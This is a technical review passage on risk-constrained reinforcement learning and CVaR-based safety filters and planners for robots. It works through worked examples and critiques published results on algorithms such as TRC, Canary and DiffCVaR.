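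Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, extended the method to CVaR. They assume the discounted total cost is Gaussian and estimate its mean and mean square, which give its standard deviation. The CVaR is then the mean plus about 1.65 standard deviations for the 12.5% tail they used. They prove an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR, but one term of the bound grows with the distance between the old and new policies and would force very small updates. The algorithm omits this term, so the bound becomes an approximation accurate only for small policy changes.

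Kim and Oh tested TRC on a Jackal, a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They trained each policy in simulation and then ran it ten times on the real robot without further training.

| Algorithm | What it limits | Reward | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | CVaR, with a trust region | 12.5 | 0 of 10 |
| CPO | Average cost, with a trust region | 3.2 | 4 of 10 |
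| WCSAC | CVaR, with a multiplier | −0.6 | 0 of 10 |

WCSAC avoided collisions but did not do the task. Kim and Oh suggest that large violations early in training raised its multiplier and made the policy too cautious.

Ten runs are too few to show that collisions are rare. A robot that hits something in one run out of five would still complete ten runs without a collision about 11% of the time. The reported CVaR for TRC, 0.024 against a limit of 0.025, also comes from the Gaussian formula, which describes rare, large costs badly. Collisions produced such costs in this task because each one ended the run and added a cost for every remaining step.

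### Optimized certainty equivalents

Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. They have the same form as Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, but the function applied to X − z can vary. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to add a risk limit to any standard learning algorithm.

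Suppose the limit concerns a robot's speed v, and r is the reward at a step. With z and λ fixed, the algorithm trains a policy on the modified reward

r + λ(d − z − (v − z)₊/p).

It then takes one gradient step on λ and one on z, and trains the policy again. The threshold z should converge to the quantile of v at the chosen confidence level. In Lee and colleagues' simulated walking and running tasks, z settled at the quantile of the speeds measured after training.

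They also prove that, for a fixed z, the problem with a multiplier has the same optimal value as the constrained problem, provided that some policy stays strictly within the limit. If this holds for a range of z around the best value, the result extends to the full problem. Training can still stop at a local solution, and it is slow because each step on λ and z requires a nearly optimal policy. The experiments took 5 to 18 million time steps, which would be 28 to 100 hours of play at the air-hockey arm's 50 steps a second.

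This limit applies to single steps, pooled over all times and runs, not to a run's total cost. Suppose 1,000 runs of 500 steps contain 500 unsafe steps. They could all fall in one run, or 500 runs could have one each. The distribution of single steps is the same in both cases, so either both satisfy the constraint or both violate it. The benefit is that the policy doesn't need to track the cost it has already accumulated.

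On four simulated navigation tasks, Lee and colleagues compared their algorithm with proximal policy optimization (PPO) without a limit.

| Task | Cost without a limit | Cost with the limit | Reward without a limit | Reward with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

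The zero costs are impressive, but they are weak evidence about CVaR. A step in these tasks is either safe or unsafe, so the CVaR limit amounts to a stricter limit on the average cost. The figures also cover only the last ten runs of each policy. A policy with a 10% chance of a costly run would show no cost in ten runs about 35% of the time.

### Why rare violations are hard to learn from

Suppose a policy exceeds its budget in a fraction q = 0.1% of runs. A batch of N = 1,000 runs then contains one violation on average. The standard deviation of the estimated violation rate, relative to the true rate, is

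√((1 − q)/(qN)) ≈ 1,

so the typical error is as large as the rate itself. About 37% of batches contain no violation at all, and the algorithm cannot learn from them which actions cause one. To bring the relative error down to 10%, the robot would need 100,000 runs, or about 12 days of continuous play in ten-second episodes. It would also need new runs after each update, because the policy has changed.

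Tangri and Calliess compare three ways of estimating a limit on the tail. The indicator method counts the runs that exceed the budget. The CVaR method averages the excess cost in the worst fraction p of runs. The moment method infers the risk from the means of C and C². In the table, f is the fraction of runs with any cost, and the last column assumes p = q = 0.1%.

| Method | Runs that contribute | Relative variance is proportional to | Contributing runs in a batch of 1,000 |
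|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Those over the budget | 1/(qN) | 1 |
| CVaR | The worst fraction p | 1/(pN) | 1 |
| Moments | Those with any cost | 1/(fN) | 1,000 if every run has a cost |

These rates apply both to the estimated risk and to its gradient, which the algorithm uses to update the policy. They depend on several assumptions. An upper limit on costs can make the CVaR itself easier to estimate, but not its gradient. In a small simulated task, the noise of the first two methods grew as the allowed violation rate fell, while that of the moment method stayed level.

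The moment method is most useful when every run has some cost, as with energy use. If the air-hockey arm incurs a cost only when the mallet crosses the edge, which happens in 0.1% of runs, then f is also 0.1% and all three methods depend on the same run. An engineer could instead assign a small cost to coming close to the edge, but the limit would then apply to a different quantity. The moment method also needs an assumption or a bound to turn the two moments into a probability.

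### Canary

Canary, the algorithm that Tangri and Calliess propose, uses Cantelli's inequality for this purpose. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of C, the constraint is

μ + σ√((1 − p)/p) ≤ d.

For an allowed violation rate of 2%, the square root is 7, so the average cost must stay seven standard deviations below the budget. The Gaussian CVaR multiplier at the same level is 2.4.

Canary uses a trust region like CPO's, for which it has to write both moments as sums over time steps. The mean already has this form. For the square, let c_t be the cost at step t and y_t the total cost before it. Then, without discounting,

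C² = Σ (c_t² + 2y_t c_t).

If a run has costs of 1, 0 and 2, the three terms are 1, 0 and 4 + 2 × 1 × 2 = 8. They add up to 9, which is 3². Since the sum includes y_t, the cost so far, the policy must receive y_t as an additional input.

Each update maximises the predicted reward subject to the Cantelli constraint and to μ ≤ d. If the trust region contains no policy that meets both constraints, Canary reduces μ until μ ≤ d, then tries to satisfy the Cantelli constraint. Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how far an update can overshoot the constraint, but the bound leaves out estimation errors and becomes very loose as the discount factor approaches 1, the value their experiments use for the cost.

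Canary was tested on three simulated tasks, with an allowed violation rate of 2% and 30 training runs each. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has a battery budget. In PointGoal, a robot must avoid hazards on its way to a target. IcyLake is a walk across a 4 × 4 grid with icy tiles. CVaR-CPO uses a trust region and a critic that predicts the distribution of the cost. In these tests, CPO limits the indicator.

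| | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, Canary | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Violation rate, CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Violation rate, CPO | 3.0% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| Training runs within 2%, Canary | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| Training runs within 2%, CVaR-CPO | 0% | 87% | 53% |
| Reward, Canary | 81 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| Reward, CVaR-CPO | 123 | 6.4 | 0.93 |
| Reward, PPO without a limit | 1,321 | 69 | 1.0 |

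Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task. Tangri and Calliess call it the only method that reliably satisfied the constraint on every task. However, on two of the tasks, four of the 30 training runs ended above 2%, and by this measure Canary did no better than CVaR-CPO on PointGoal.

Canary violated the limit less often than CVaR-CPO but earned 28% to 38% less reward. On EcoAnt, part of CVaR-CPO's higher reward came from using too much battery, since it broke the limit in every training run. The fairest comparison is PointGoal, where the two methods were equally reliable. CVaR-CPO earned more there, but its reward varied so much between training runs that the difference may be due to chance.

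On EcoAnt and PointGoal, Canary never satisfied its own constraint, which requires the budget to be at least 7 standard deviations above the average cost. The budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above it on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. At these distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the violation rates are at most 2.6% and 3.8%. These limits hold even for the worst possible distribution, so the true rates could be lower, and both were below 2%.

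A Gaussian tail would have been badly wrong in the other direction. At the same distances, it predicts about one violation in a billion runs on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal, but the actual rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher, respectively. WCSAC and TRC both rely on a Gaussian tail. The error is probably much smaller at TRC's 12.5% level, which is closer to the centre of the distribution, but a designer would have little reason to trust the same formula for a limit of one in a million.

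### When the task prevents a safe tail

A better estimate of the tail is not always enough. Tetteh and Fleming found severe tails in policies trained with five standard algorithms and tried to remove those tails with four kinds of stricter constraint, which they tested on simulated navigation. They defined a policy as safe if the average cost of its worst 10% of runs was at most 25.

- A critic predicted whether the robot could still avoid a violation. Where it could not, the policy ignored the reward and tried only to reduce the danger.
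- The robot observed how much of its budget remained, and received a penalty instead of a reward once it had spent everything.
- The multiplier followed the tail of the ten most recent runs. In the version based on CVaR, the worst 10% was a single run.
- A critic predicted 32 quantiles of the future cost, and the policy paid a penalty for the highest ones.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, while the average cost of the worst runs stayed above about 130.

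The results were much better for simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. An algorithm that penalised the tail met the limit in every training run on three of four tasks and still earned a high reward. A version that penalised the average cost did the same on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. In single training runs, ordinary multiplier methods also produced safe tails when given a smaller average budget. These policies could therefore be trained without a tail measure, although one was useful for checking them.

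Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an algorithm can control the tail only if the robot can often produce runs that are both safe and successful. A running robot can stay safe in every run by slowing down slightly, but on one navigation task only 7% of runs were both safe and successful. When they varied the number of hazards on another task, the average cost of the worst 10% of runs was 41 with one hazard, 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen, though each figure comes from a single training run.

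Experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that more training might help. On the Goal task, where none of the four stricter constraints worked, their policy had no cost in its last ten runs and kept 62% of the unconstrained reward. They trained it for ten million steps, while Tetteh and Fleming trained their main comparisons for one million or fewer. Measuring the tail of the longer-trained policy's costs over several hundred runs would show whether the problem lies in the task or in the amount of training.

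Such measurements are still uncommon. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) imposes a CVaR limit on the cost, but Tetteh and Fleming point out that its benchmark tables report only the average.

### A limit set at the start can change midway

A CVaR limit on a whole run is also time-inconsistent, meaning that a plan can satisfy the limit at the start and break it when the robot checks again halfway through, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

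Suppose a run has two steps and its 95% CVaR must be at most 50. In the first step, the puck has a 10% chance of stopping near the edge. In the second, the arm strikes it. A strike near the edge has a 20% chance of an overshoot with a cost of 100, and all other strikes are safe.

At the start, the probability of an overshoot is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. The worst 5% of runs therefore consist of the 2% that overshoot, which cost 100 each, and 3% that cost nothing, so the CVaR is 40 and the plan meets the constraint. If the puck stops near the edge, the probability of an overshoot rises to 20%, so every run in the worst 5% costs 100. The CVaR is then 100, and the same strike violates the constraint.

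The opposite can also happen. Suppose that after the first step the robot is in state A or state B with equal probability. In A the run will have a cost of 50. In B it will have a cost of 100 with a probability of 2.5% and otherwise zero. The CVaR over the worst 5% of runs is 50 in both states, so both pass. Measured from the start, though, the worst 5% consists of 1.25% of runs with a cost of 100 and 3.75% with a cost of 50, so the CVaR is 62.5, which fails.

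Most learning algorithms calculate the value of an action from the value of the state that follows. This works only if the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the robot got there. Under a CVaR limit, the best way to continue also depends on the cost so far and on what could have happened in other runs.

One remedy is to add the accumulated cost to the state. For a fixed z, E[(C − z)₊] is the average of an end-of-run penalty that depends only on this cost, so a standard algorithm can then minimise it. The algorithm still has to search for z separately, and the robot has to learn what to do for many combinations of state and accumulated cost. The robot also keeps to the assessment made at the start of the run. When the puck stops near the edge, the robot still strikes it, although the chance of an overshoot is now 20%. Under a VaR limit, a run that has exceeded the budget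 already counts as a violation, so the robot has no reason under this constraint to prevent further damage.

The other remedy is a nested risk measure. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the run, and at each step it takes the CVaR of the sum of the immediate cost and the risk already computed for the next state.

| | CVaR of the whole run | CVaR after the first step | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
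| Strike near the edge | 40 | 100 near the edge, 0 elsewhere | 100 |
| States A and B | 62.5 | 50 in both | 50 |

A nested measure avoids contradictions between risk assessments made at different times, but its value no longer describes the worst 5% of runs. In the second example, a plan satisfies the nested limit even though its whole-run CVaR is above that limit. Over many steps, a nested measure is usually extremely conservative because it counts bad luck at every step. If each of 500 steps adds an independent Gaussian cost with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the 95% CVaR of the total is 46, while the nested CVaR is 500 × 2.06, or about 1,030.

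Many practical algorithms mix the two views. A critic like WCSAC's predicts future cost from the present state, so the strike near the edge would count as a 20% risk. In a multiplier based on completed runs, the same strike would count as a 2% risk. Tetteh and Fleming warn that such quantities are not interchangeable. Discounting adds to the mismatch. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 500 steps ahead has less than 1% of its weight in the critic's prediction, but it counts in full when an engineer adds up the cost of the run.

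## Risk constraints in planners and safety filters on the robot

A trained policy can still propose a dangerous action in a state that was rare during training. Engineers can also impose a risk constraint while the robot runs, using either a safety filter or a predictive planner. A safety filter changes the policy's proposed action as little as possible to satisfy the constraint. A predictive planner chooses the action itself by optimising a short future trajectory under the constraint.

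### One control cycle of a safety filter

Most of these filters use the function h = −c(s), called a control barrier function. In the running example it is the mallet's distance inside the edge. If the filter only required h ≥ 0 at the next step, the mallet could rush right up to the edge. The usual condition is stricter:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now), with γ between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0.5, the mallet may use up at most half of its remaining distance in one step.

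Noise makes h(next) random. A CVaR barrier function replaces it with its CVaR over the lower tail:

CVaR(h(next)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now).

Wang and colleagues take this condition from Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames, who applied it to two-legged walking in 2021. They assume the robot knows the current state exactly and is uncertain only about the next one.

Suppose random pushes move the mallet between steps by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, so the CVaR of a push at 95% confidence is 1.03 cm. At 50 steps a second, one cycle looks like this.

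1. The arm measures that the mallet is 4 cm inside the edge.
2. The policy proposes a speed of 80 cm/s towards the edge.
3. The filter works out which speeds satisfy the condition. A speed of u gives a CVaR of 4 − 0.02u − 1.03, which must be at least 2, so u can be at most 48 cm/s.
4. The filter picks the permitted speed closest to the proposal, 48 cm/s, and the arm carries it out.

If the policy had proposed 30 cm/s, the filter would have left the action alone.

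The margin also depends on γ, so two robots with the same noise and confidence level can keep very different distances from the edge. The mallet can stand still only where γh is at least 1.03 cm, which is 2.1 cm inside the edge for γ = 0.5 and 10.3 cm for γ = 0.1. If the mallet is any closer, the filter moves it back even when the policy's action is to stay. Only γ = 1 gives the fixed margin of 1.03 cm.

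### One control cycle of a predictive planner

A filter that checks one step ahead can allow a movement that the robot cannot stop. Suppose the mallet moves towards the edge at 100 cm/s, and the arm can change its speed by at most 20 cm/s per step. At 8 cm inside the edge, the condition permits up to 148 cm/s, so the filter does nothing. One step later, at 6 cm, the limit is 98 cm/s. After another step, the mallet is 4 cm inside and the limit is about 49 cm/s, but the arm can slow down only to 78 cm/s, so it has no permitted action left.

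A planner avoids this by looking further ahead.

1. It measures the mallet's position and speed.
2. It predicts how the uncertainty grows. With independent pushes, the CVaR margin rises from 1.0 cm after one step to 2.3 cm after five.
3. It searches for the sequence of commands that best serves the task while every predicted position keeps its margin.
4. It carries out the first command, discards the rest and starts again from a new measurement.

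The mallet needs 4 cm to stop at full braking, so a plan that ends in a stop after five steps needs 4 + 2.3 = 6.3 cm. The planner has to start braking at 8 cm, because another step at full speed would leave only 6 cm.

A filter can do the same if its function h already includes the braking distance, like the speed-dependent constraint that ATACOM needs for an arm with acceleration control. The planner does not need such a formula, but it has to optimise all steps together, which takes more computation. Chang and colleagues combine a planner with a filter on a road vehicle. A predictive planner without a risk constraint follows the route, and a CVaR filter then corrects the planned acceleration and steering.

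### When the problem is a quadratic program and when it is a cone program

A filter that acts 50 times a second has at most 20 milliseconds to compute each action, and the form of its constraints affects whether it can finish in time. The filter minimises the squared difference between its action u and the proposed one. If every constraint is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly and reliably.

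Many filters obtain linear constraints by using the rate of change of h instead of its next value. They require H ≥ 0, where H is the rate of change of h plus a constant times h. For many robots H is linear in the action, so under Gaussian noise its mean is a·u + b. With the CVaR multiplier k, which is 2.06 at 95% confidence, the condition becomes

a·u + b − kσ ≥ 0.

If the action does not affect σ, the constraint is linear and the filter solves a quadratic program. For example, the model treats uncertainty about a pedestrian's next step as independent of the robot's command.

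If the action does affect the noise, σ becomes the length of a vector that depends on u:

a·u + b ≥ k‖Gu + g‖.

This is a second-order cone constraint, which is still convex but needs a more general solver. Suppose the only noise is an error in the mallet's speed, with a standard deviation of 20% of the commanded speed. Under γ = 0.5, this error lowers the speed limit for a mallet 4 cm inside the edge from 100 cm/s to 71 cm/s, because the margin grows with the speed.

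The same distinction applies to planners with linear dynamics. If the feedback is fixed, the margins are fixed too and the planner solves a quadratic program, but optimising the feedback as well can turn the margins into cone constraints.

In *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles*, Liao and Yang (2026) derive the cone constraint for a truck, but they call it non-convex and solve it through a series of approximations. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* correctly classifies a constraint of this form as convex, so a cone solver could handle it directly. Liao and Yang's final optimisation problem also adds kσ where it should subtract it. With that sign, the constraint really is non-convex, and more noise would loosen the limit. Their code probably has the right sign, because removing the term in simulation made the truck slide more.

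Filters that predict the squared distance to a person one step ahead fit neither form. The robot may pass on the left or right but not through the middle, so the set of permitted actions is not convex. The crowd filter that Wang and colleagues built in 2025 has this problem.

### Choosing the risk level in a crowd

In a crowd, a strict risk level often leaves the robot with no permitted action, while a loose one brings it too close to people. So the 2025 filter by Wang and colleagues chooses the level again at every step. It tests a list of values for the allowed tail p in parallel, from near zero up to a cap, and uses the smallest that permits some action. It also enlarges the required distance around people who approach, by 41% for someone heading straight at the robot, and leaves it unchanged for people moving away.

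They tested the filter in a simulated 12-metre square with five moving obstacles that did not avoid the robot.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Collided | Had a step with no permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive risk, enlarged distance | 92% | 6% | 0% |
| Fixed p = 1%, enlarged distance | 68% | 1% | 31% |
| Fixed p = 99%, enlarged distance | 74% | 5% | 21% |
| Adaptive risk, plain distance | 86% | 13% | 0% |

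Adapting the tail level eliminated every step at which the robot had no permitted action, but the robot collided more often than with a fixed 1% tail. Wang and colleagues count a run as a failure if any step has no permitted action, even if nothing hits the robot. If a robot could safely wait at those steps, the fixed 1% level might be the better choice.

*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by the same five researchers, lets a neural network set the risk. The network outputs a proposed command and, for each nearby obstacle, an allowed tail probability and an extra distance. A quadratic program turns these into the final command. Training can pass gradients through the program's solution, so the network learns which settings lead to good runs. The tail probabilities for the three nearest obstacles always total 50%, so the network learns how to divide the risk but not how much to take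 in total.

DiffCVaR describes each obstacle's motion with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of several bell curves. In the tests, an obstacle has a 60% chance of continuing forward and a 20% chance each of swerving left or right. The filter applies a separate linear CVaR constraint to each component, so three obstacles with three components each give nine constraints. If H is negative with probability at most p under each component, the same is true under the whole mixture, so the chance constraint holds.

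Wang and colleagues also say that meeting these separate constraints is enough to satisfy the CVaR constraint on the mixture, which is not true in general. Suppose H has two equally likely components, one with a mean of 2.06 and a standard deviation of 1, the other with a mean of 20.6 and a standard deviation of 10. Each has a 95% CVaR of zero, but the mixture's CVaR is −0.6. The separate constraints also do not depend on the weights, so a swerve with a 1% probability restricts the robot as much as one with a 60% probability.

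DiffCVaR reached the goal in 97.0% of 500 simulated runs among 20 obstacles and collided in 2.6%. BarrierNet, which also learns through a filter but ignores uncertainty, reached the goal in 83.2%. A standard policy with a filter added only after training reached it in 65.0%. The 2025 adaptive filter, which had an advantage in the earlier, less crowded test, reached it in 52.0%, no better than a CVaR filter with a fixed risk level (54.6%) or a filter that ignored the noise (57.0%).

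A further comparison separates what the network learned.

| What the network sets | Reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Division of risk and extra distance | 97.0% |
| Extra distance only | 92.0% |
| Division of risk only | 85.4% |
| Neither | 84.8% |

Learning to divide the risk made almost no difference by itself and helped only when combined with the extra distance. Slower driving may also explain some of the robot's safety. The main comparison lists an average travel time of 6.9 seconds for DiffCVaR, but the comparison of its parts lists 14.4 seconds for the same success rate. The network without a filter took 6.4 seconds. With 30 obstacles, DiffCVaR reached the goal in 88.2% of runs and took 16.3 seconds on average. The simulator also gave the filter the true parameters of the mixture, which a real robot would have to estimate.

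### Working from samples under water

An underwater robot may lose sight of another vehicle behind bubbles or see a reflection in its place. The samples that represent its belief about the other vehicle's position then often form several clusters. In *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions*, Han, Vahs and Tumova (2025) build a filter directly on such samples. They compute h for each sample and use a cautious estimate of the VaR or CVaR of h as the barrier function.

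The filter estimates VaR by picking one of the sorted values of h. With 200 samples and an allowed tail of 10%, the plain estimate would be the 20th smallest value. To be 95% sure of not overestimating the true VaR, the filter uses the 13th smallest. With 5,000 samples it can use about the 465th, which is proportionally much closer to the plain estimate, the 500th. At 95% confidence, the method needs at least 29 samples for a 10% tail, 299 for a 1% tail, and about 150,000 for a tail of one in 50,000.

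Han and colleagues ran 100 simulated encounters for each of three sample sizes. The table adds up the three sets.

| Barrier function based on | Reached the target | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 294 of 300 | 6 | 0 |
| CVaR | 274 of 300 | 2 | 24 |
| Average | 104 of 300 | 196 | 0 |

Constraining VaR or CVaR was far safer than constraining the average. CVaR led to four fewer collisions than VaR, which could be due to chance, but it left the robot stuck in 8% of runs. This is consistent with the criticism in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that CVaR-based controllers can be quite conservative in practice. The VaR filter took about 1.1 milliseconds per step even with 5,000 samples.

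In another test, the other vehicle moved 20% faster than the robot assumed. The robot collided in 11 of 100 runs with the VaR filter, but only once with a version that allowed for the assumed distribution being wrong. With its settings, that version amounts to using the second-worst of 500 samples.

### Road vehicles, off-road driving and legged robots

Chang and colleagues ran their CVaR filter on a full-scale autonomous vehicle. In each cycle, the software combines the obstacle positions from a camera, a laser scanner and a radio link into one distribution. The planner proposes an acceleration and a steering angle, the filter corrects them using samples from the combined distribution, and the vehicle's control network passes the result to the actuators. The vehicle avoided a moving obstacle that entered its path.

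The success rates come from simulation, with 100 runs per setting. When the vehicle's own position had an error of 0.5 metres, a standard barrier filter kept the required clearance in 67% of runs. Combining the sensors into one distribution raised this to 75%, and the CVaR constraint raised it to 97%. In its successful runs, the CVaR filter also stayed 0.5 metres further from the obstacle on average than the standard filter, and almost 2 metres further than the filter that only combined the sensors. A larger safety distance might therefore have achieved part of the gain. When the radio link also had an offset of one metre, the standard filter improved from 67% to 92%, which is hard to explain. The offset may have happened to shift the estimated position in a harmless direction.

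The main uncertainty off-road is how the vehicle responds to steering. Liao and Yang simulated a 45-tonne, six-wheeled mining truck and limited its sideslip angle, which is the angle between the direction the truck points and the direction it travels. At each step, the controller predicts the truck's response, compares it with the response measured 50 milliseconds later and updates its estimate of the noise. Older errors gradually lose weight, so the estimate mainly reflects the last five seconds. The safety margin grows on surfaces where the truck responds unpredictably.

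In a double lane change on patchy ground, the sideslip angle peaked at 1.1° with this controller and at 20.5° with a standard barrier filter, against a limit of 8.6°. On a slippery, winding course, the peaks were 2.2° and 3.8°, respectively. The second comparison is less certain because the paper also says the standard filter lost control on that course, with an angle above 12°.

Liao and Yang then tested the controller on the winding course with parts removed. Without the CVaR margin, the sideslip angle peaked at 2.4° instead of 2.2°, still far below the limit. Without the noise learning, it peaked at only 1.9°, but the truck drove almost straight ahead and ended up 87 metres off its path on average. The noise learning therefore mattered much more than the risk measure in this test.

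Few of these methods have run on a real machine.

| Robot | Work | Test on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot in a crowd | Wang and colleagues, both designs | No |
| Underwater vehicle | Han and colleagues | No |
| Mining truck | Liao and Yang | No |
| Road vehicle | Chang and colleagues | Yes |
| Four-legged robot | *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* | Yes, with chance constraints instead of CVaR |

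### When no action is permitted

A large margin can leave the robot without any permitted action. Suppose the mallet has to pass between the edge and an obstacle with 1.5 cm free on each side, under the same pushes as before and with γ = 0.5. If it stays in the middle, the CVaR of its next distance to either side is 1.5 − 1.03 = 0.47 cm, but the condition requires at least 0.75 cm. Moving towards one side lowers the CVaR on that side further, so no action satisfies the condition for both sides, although the probability of touching either side at the next step is only 0.27%.

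One response is to relax the risk level, as the 2025 crowd filter does. If the allowed tail rises from 5% to 17%, the multiplier falls from 2.06 to 1.5 and the mallet may stay in the middle, but the guarantee then holds only at the relaxed level. Wang and colleagues cap the risk level at 50%, and the enlarged distance around people allows a higher value. They acknowledge that sometimes no action is permitted even at the cap.

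DiffCVaR and the truck controller use slack instead. The optimiser may fall short of the condition, but a penalty keeps the shortfall small. In the example, the slack is 0.28 cm. If slack has no upper limit, the optimiser can always find an action, as long as the motors' own limits allow one, but the safety proofs assume no slack. A weaker guarantee holds if the slack is at most (1 − γ)h, which is 0.75 cm here. The CVaR of the next distance is then still non-negative, so the mallet still meets the ordinary 95% limit for that step.

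*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) limits how often a vehicle may rely on slack. A step is good if it exceeds the barrier condition by at least δ, and bad otherwise. The filter must keep the shortfall in a bad step below a cap. A monitor counts the bad steps in a sliding window and switches from a standard barrier filter to a CVaR filter when there are too many.

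Suppose the window has 20 steps of 50 milliseconds, five of them may be bad, and h may shrink by up to 5% per step. Their theorem then caps the shortfall at 1.84δ per bad step. The cap would be 3δ if surpluses from the 15 good steps kept their full value, but the theorem accounts for their decay and assumes that the bad steps come last. Under these conditions, a vehicle that is safe at the start of a window is safe at its end, though it may leave the safe set in between. The CVaR condition is the stricter of the two, so switching to it can help the vehicle regain distance but cannot create a permitted action where none exists. In simulated encounters where the pedestrian's detected position was uncertain by 5 metres, 94% to 96% of 300 runs had no collision.

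Stopping is the simplest response, and the arm planner of Quintero-Peña and colleagues uses it. It works well among stationary obstacles, but a moving obstacle can still hit a stopped robot.

Two of the designs have no response when the robot has no permitted action. Chang and colleagues exclude late detections and suddenly appearing obstacles from their road-vehicle study as rare and extreme. Han and colleagues assume in their theorem that a permitted action always exists. But their condition contains a noise term divided by the barrier function, so the required command grows without limit as the robot nears the boundary. A real motor has a maximum output, so the assumption can fail near the boundary, where the robot most needs the filter.

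### From one step to a whole run

A barrier condition limits the risk at one step, but a user wants to know whether the robot will stay safe for the whole run. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* derives how the two are related when the condition fails with probability at most p at each step.

1. The robot starts in a safe state, so h ≥ 0.
2. If it is still safe at some step, the condition holds with probability at least 1 − p. When it holds, h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h ≥ 0, so the next state is safe too.
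3. Multiplying these probabilities over N steps gives

P(safe for N steps) ≥ (1 − p)^N.

The argument requires a permitted action in every safe state. It also requires the noise at each step to follow the assumed distribution regardless of what happened before, and a camera with a constant offset violates this assumption. To keep the total risk over 500 steps to 1%, the per-step risk p must be about one in 50,000, almost the same as Boole's inequality gives.

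The designs above allow far more risk per step. Under Gaussian noise, a 95% CVaR condition can fail up to 2% of the time at each step. Over 500 steps, the formula then guarantees only a 0.005% chance of staying safe. The actual chance can be much higher, because the mallet can violate the barrier condition without crossing the edge. The next table assumes that the policy always drives the mallet towards the edge and the filter always holds it back, with the same random pushes as before.

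| γ | Average distance inside the edge | Chance of crossing at one step | Chance of crossing in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 cm | 2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 cm | 0.018% | about 8% |
| 0.25 | 4.1 cm | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 80,000 |

The guarantee is the same 0.005% in all three rows. It is accurate for γ = 1 and extremely pessimistic for γ = 0.25, where the mallet has several steps to recover from a bad push.

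This gap explains how a filter can do well in simulation while guaranteeing almost nothing. For DiffCVaR, dividing the 50% equally among three obstacles gives a failure probability of up to 20% per step. Over a 6.9-second run at ten steps per second, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about one in five million, yet the robot avoided collisions in 97.4% of runs. Liao and Yang add up the truck controller's 2% risk per step, so their bound on the probability of a violation passes 100% after about 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. They describe the bound as a conservative upper limit, not a prediction.

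CVaR barrier functions also guarantee that, if their condition holds at every step, the nested CVaR of h stays non-negative at all later steps. But this guarantee does not give a probability of staying safe. Under Gaussian pushes, the mallet always satisfies the nested limit, yet it eventually crosses the edge with probability one.

A meaningful guarantee for a whole run would require much larger margins. To limit the risk of a 69-step run to 3%, DiffCVaR would have to reduce its total failure probability per step from 20% to 0.044%. With three obstacles, the margin multiplier would rise from 1.5 to 3.6, and the robot would more often have no permitted action.

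## When the noise is not Gaussian

The Gaussian margin uses only the mean and standard deviation of the noise, but the probability of crossing the edge depends on the whole distribution. In the running example, the 99% margin is 4.7 cm. The table gives the actual violation rate at that margin for error distributions that all have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 cm.

| Shape of the errors | Actual violation rate | Margin needed for 1% |
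|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1% | 4.7 cm |
| Uniform | 0% | 3.4 cm |
| Heavy-tailed (Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom) | 1.4% | 5.2 cm |
| Skewed (exponential), long tail towards the edge | 3.6% | 7.2 cm |
| Skewed (exponential), long tail away from the edge | 0% | 2.0 cm |
| Three clusters, with 90% in the middle and 5% on each side | 4.2% | 6.4 cm |

Cantelli's bound covers every one of these shapes, but it requires 19.9 cm.

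### A pedestrian who may turn

Errors cluster when a person has a few distinct options. Suppose a pedestrian walks past a robot on their right. Over the next second, they continue straight with 90% probability, or step 60 cm to the left or right with 5% probability each. The error around each of these positions is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 cm.

1. The variance of the sideways position is 0.1 × 60² + 10² = 460 cm², so the standard deviation is 21.4 cm.
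2. The 99% Gaussian margin is 2.33 × 21.4 = 49.9 cm.
3. A person who steps to the right ends up beyond 49.9 cm with a probability of 84%.
4. The violation rate is therefore 0.05 × 0.84 = 4.2%, more than four times the limit.

A margin of 68 cm would bring the rate down to 1%.

The same formula is too cautious if the person is certain to turn and equally likely to turn left or right. The standard deviation is then 61 cm and the Gaussian margin is 141 cm, although 81 cm would be enough. The Gaussian model also puts the most likely position straight ahead, where the person will almost never be. Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, warn that a single continuous predictor can blur incompatible futures in this way.

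### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a large error falls only as a power of the error's size. For the Student-t distribution in the table, an error twice as large is about eight times rarer. For a Gaussian, an error of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one of three. *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (Ye and Tang, 2026) lists sensor faults and actuator glitches among the disturbances a controller must allow for.

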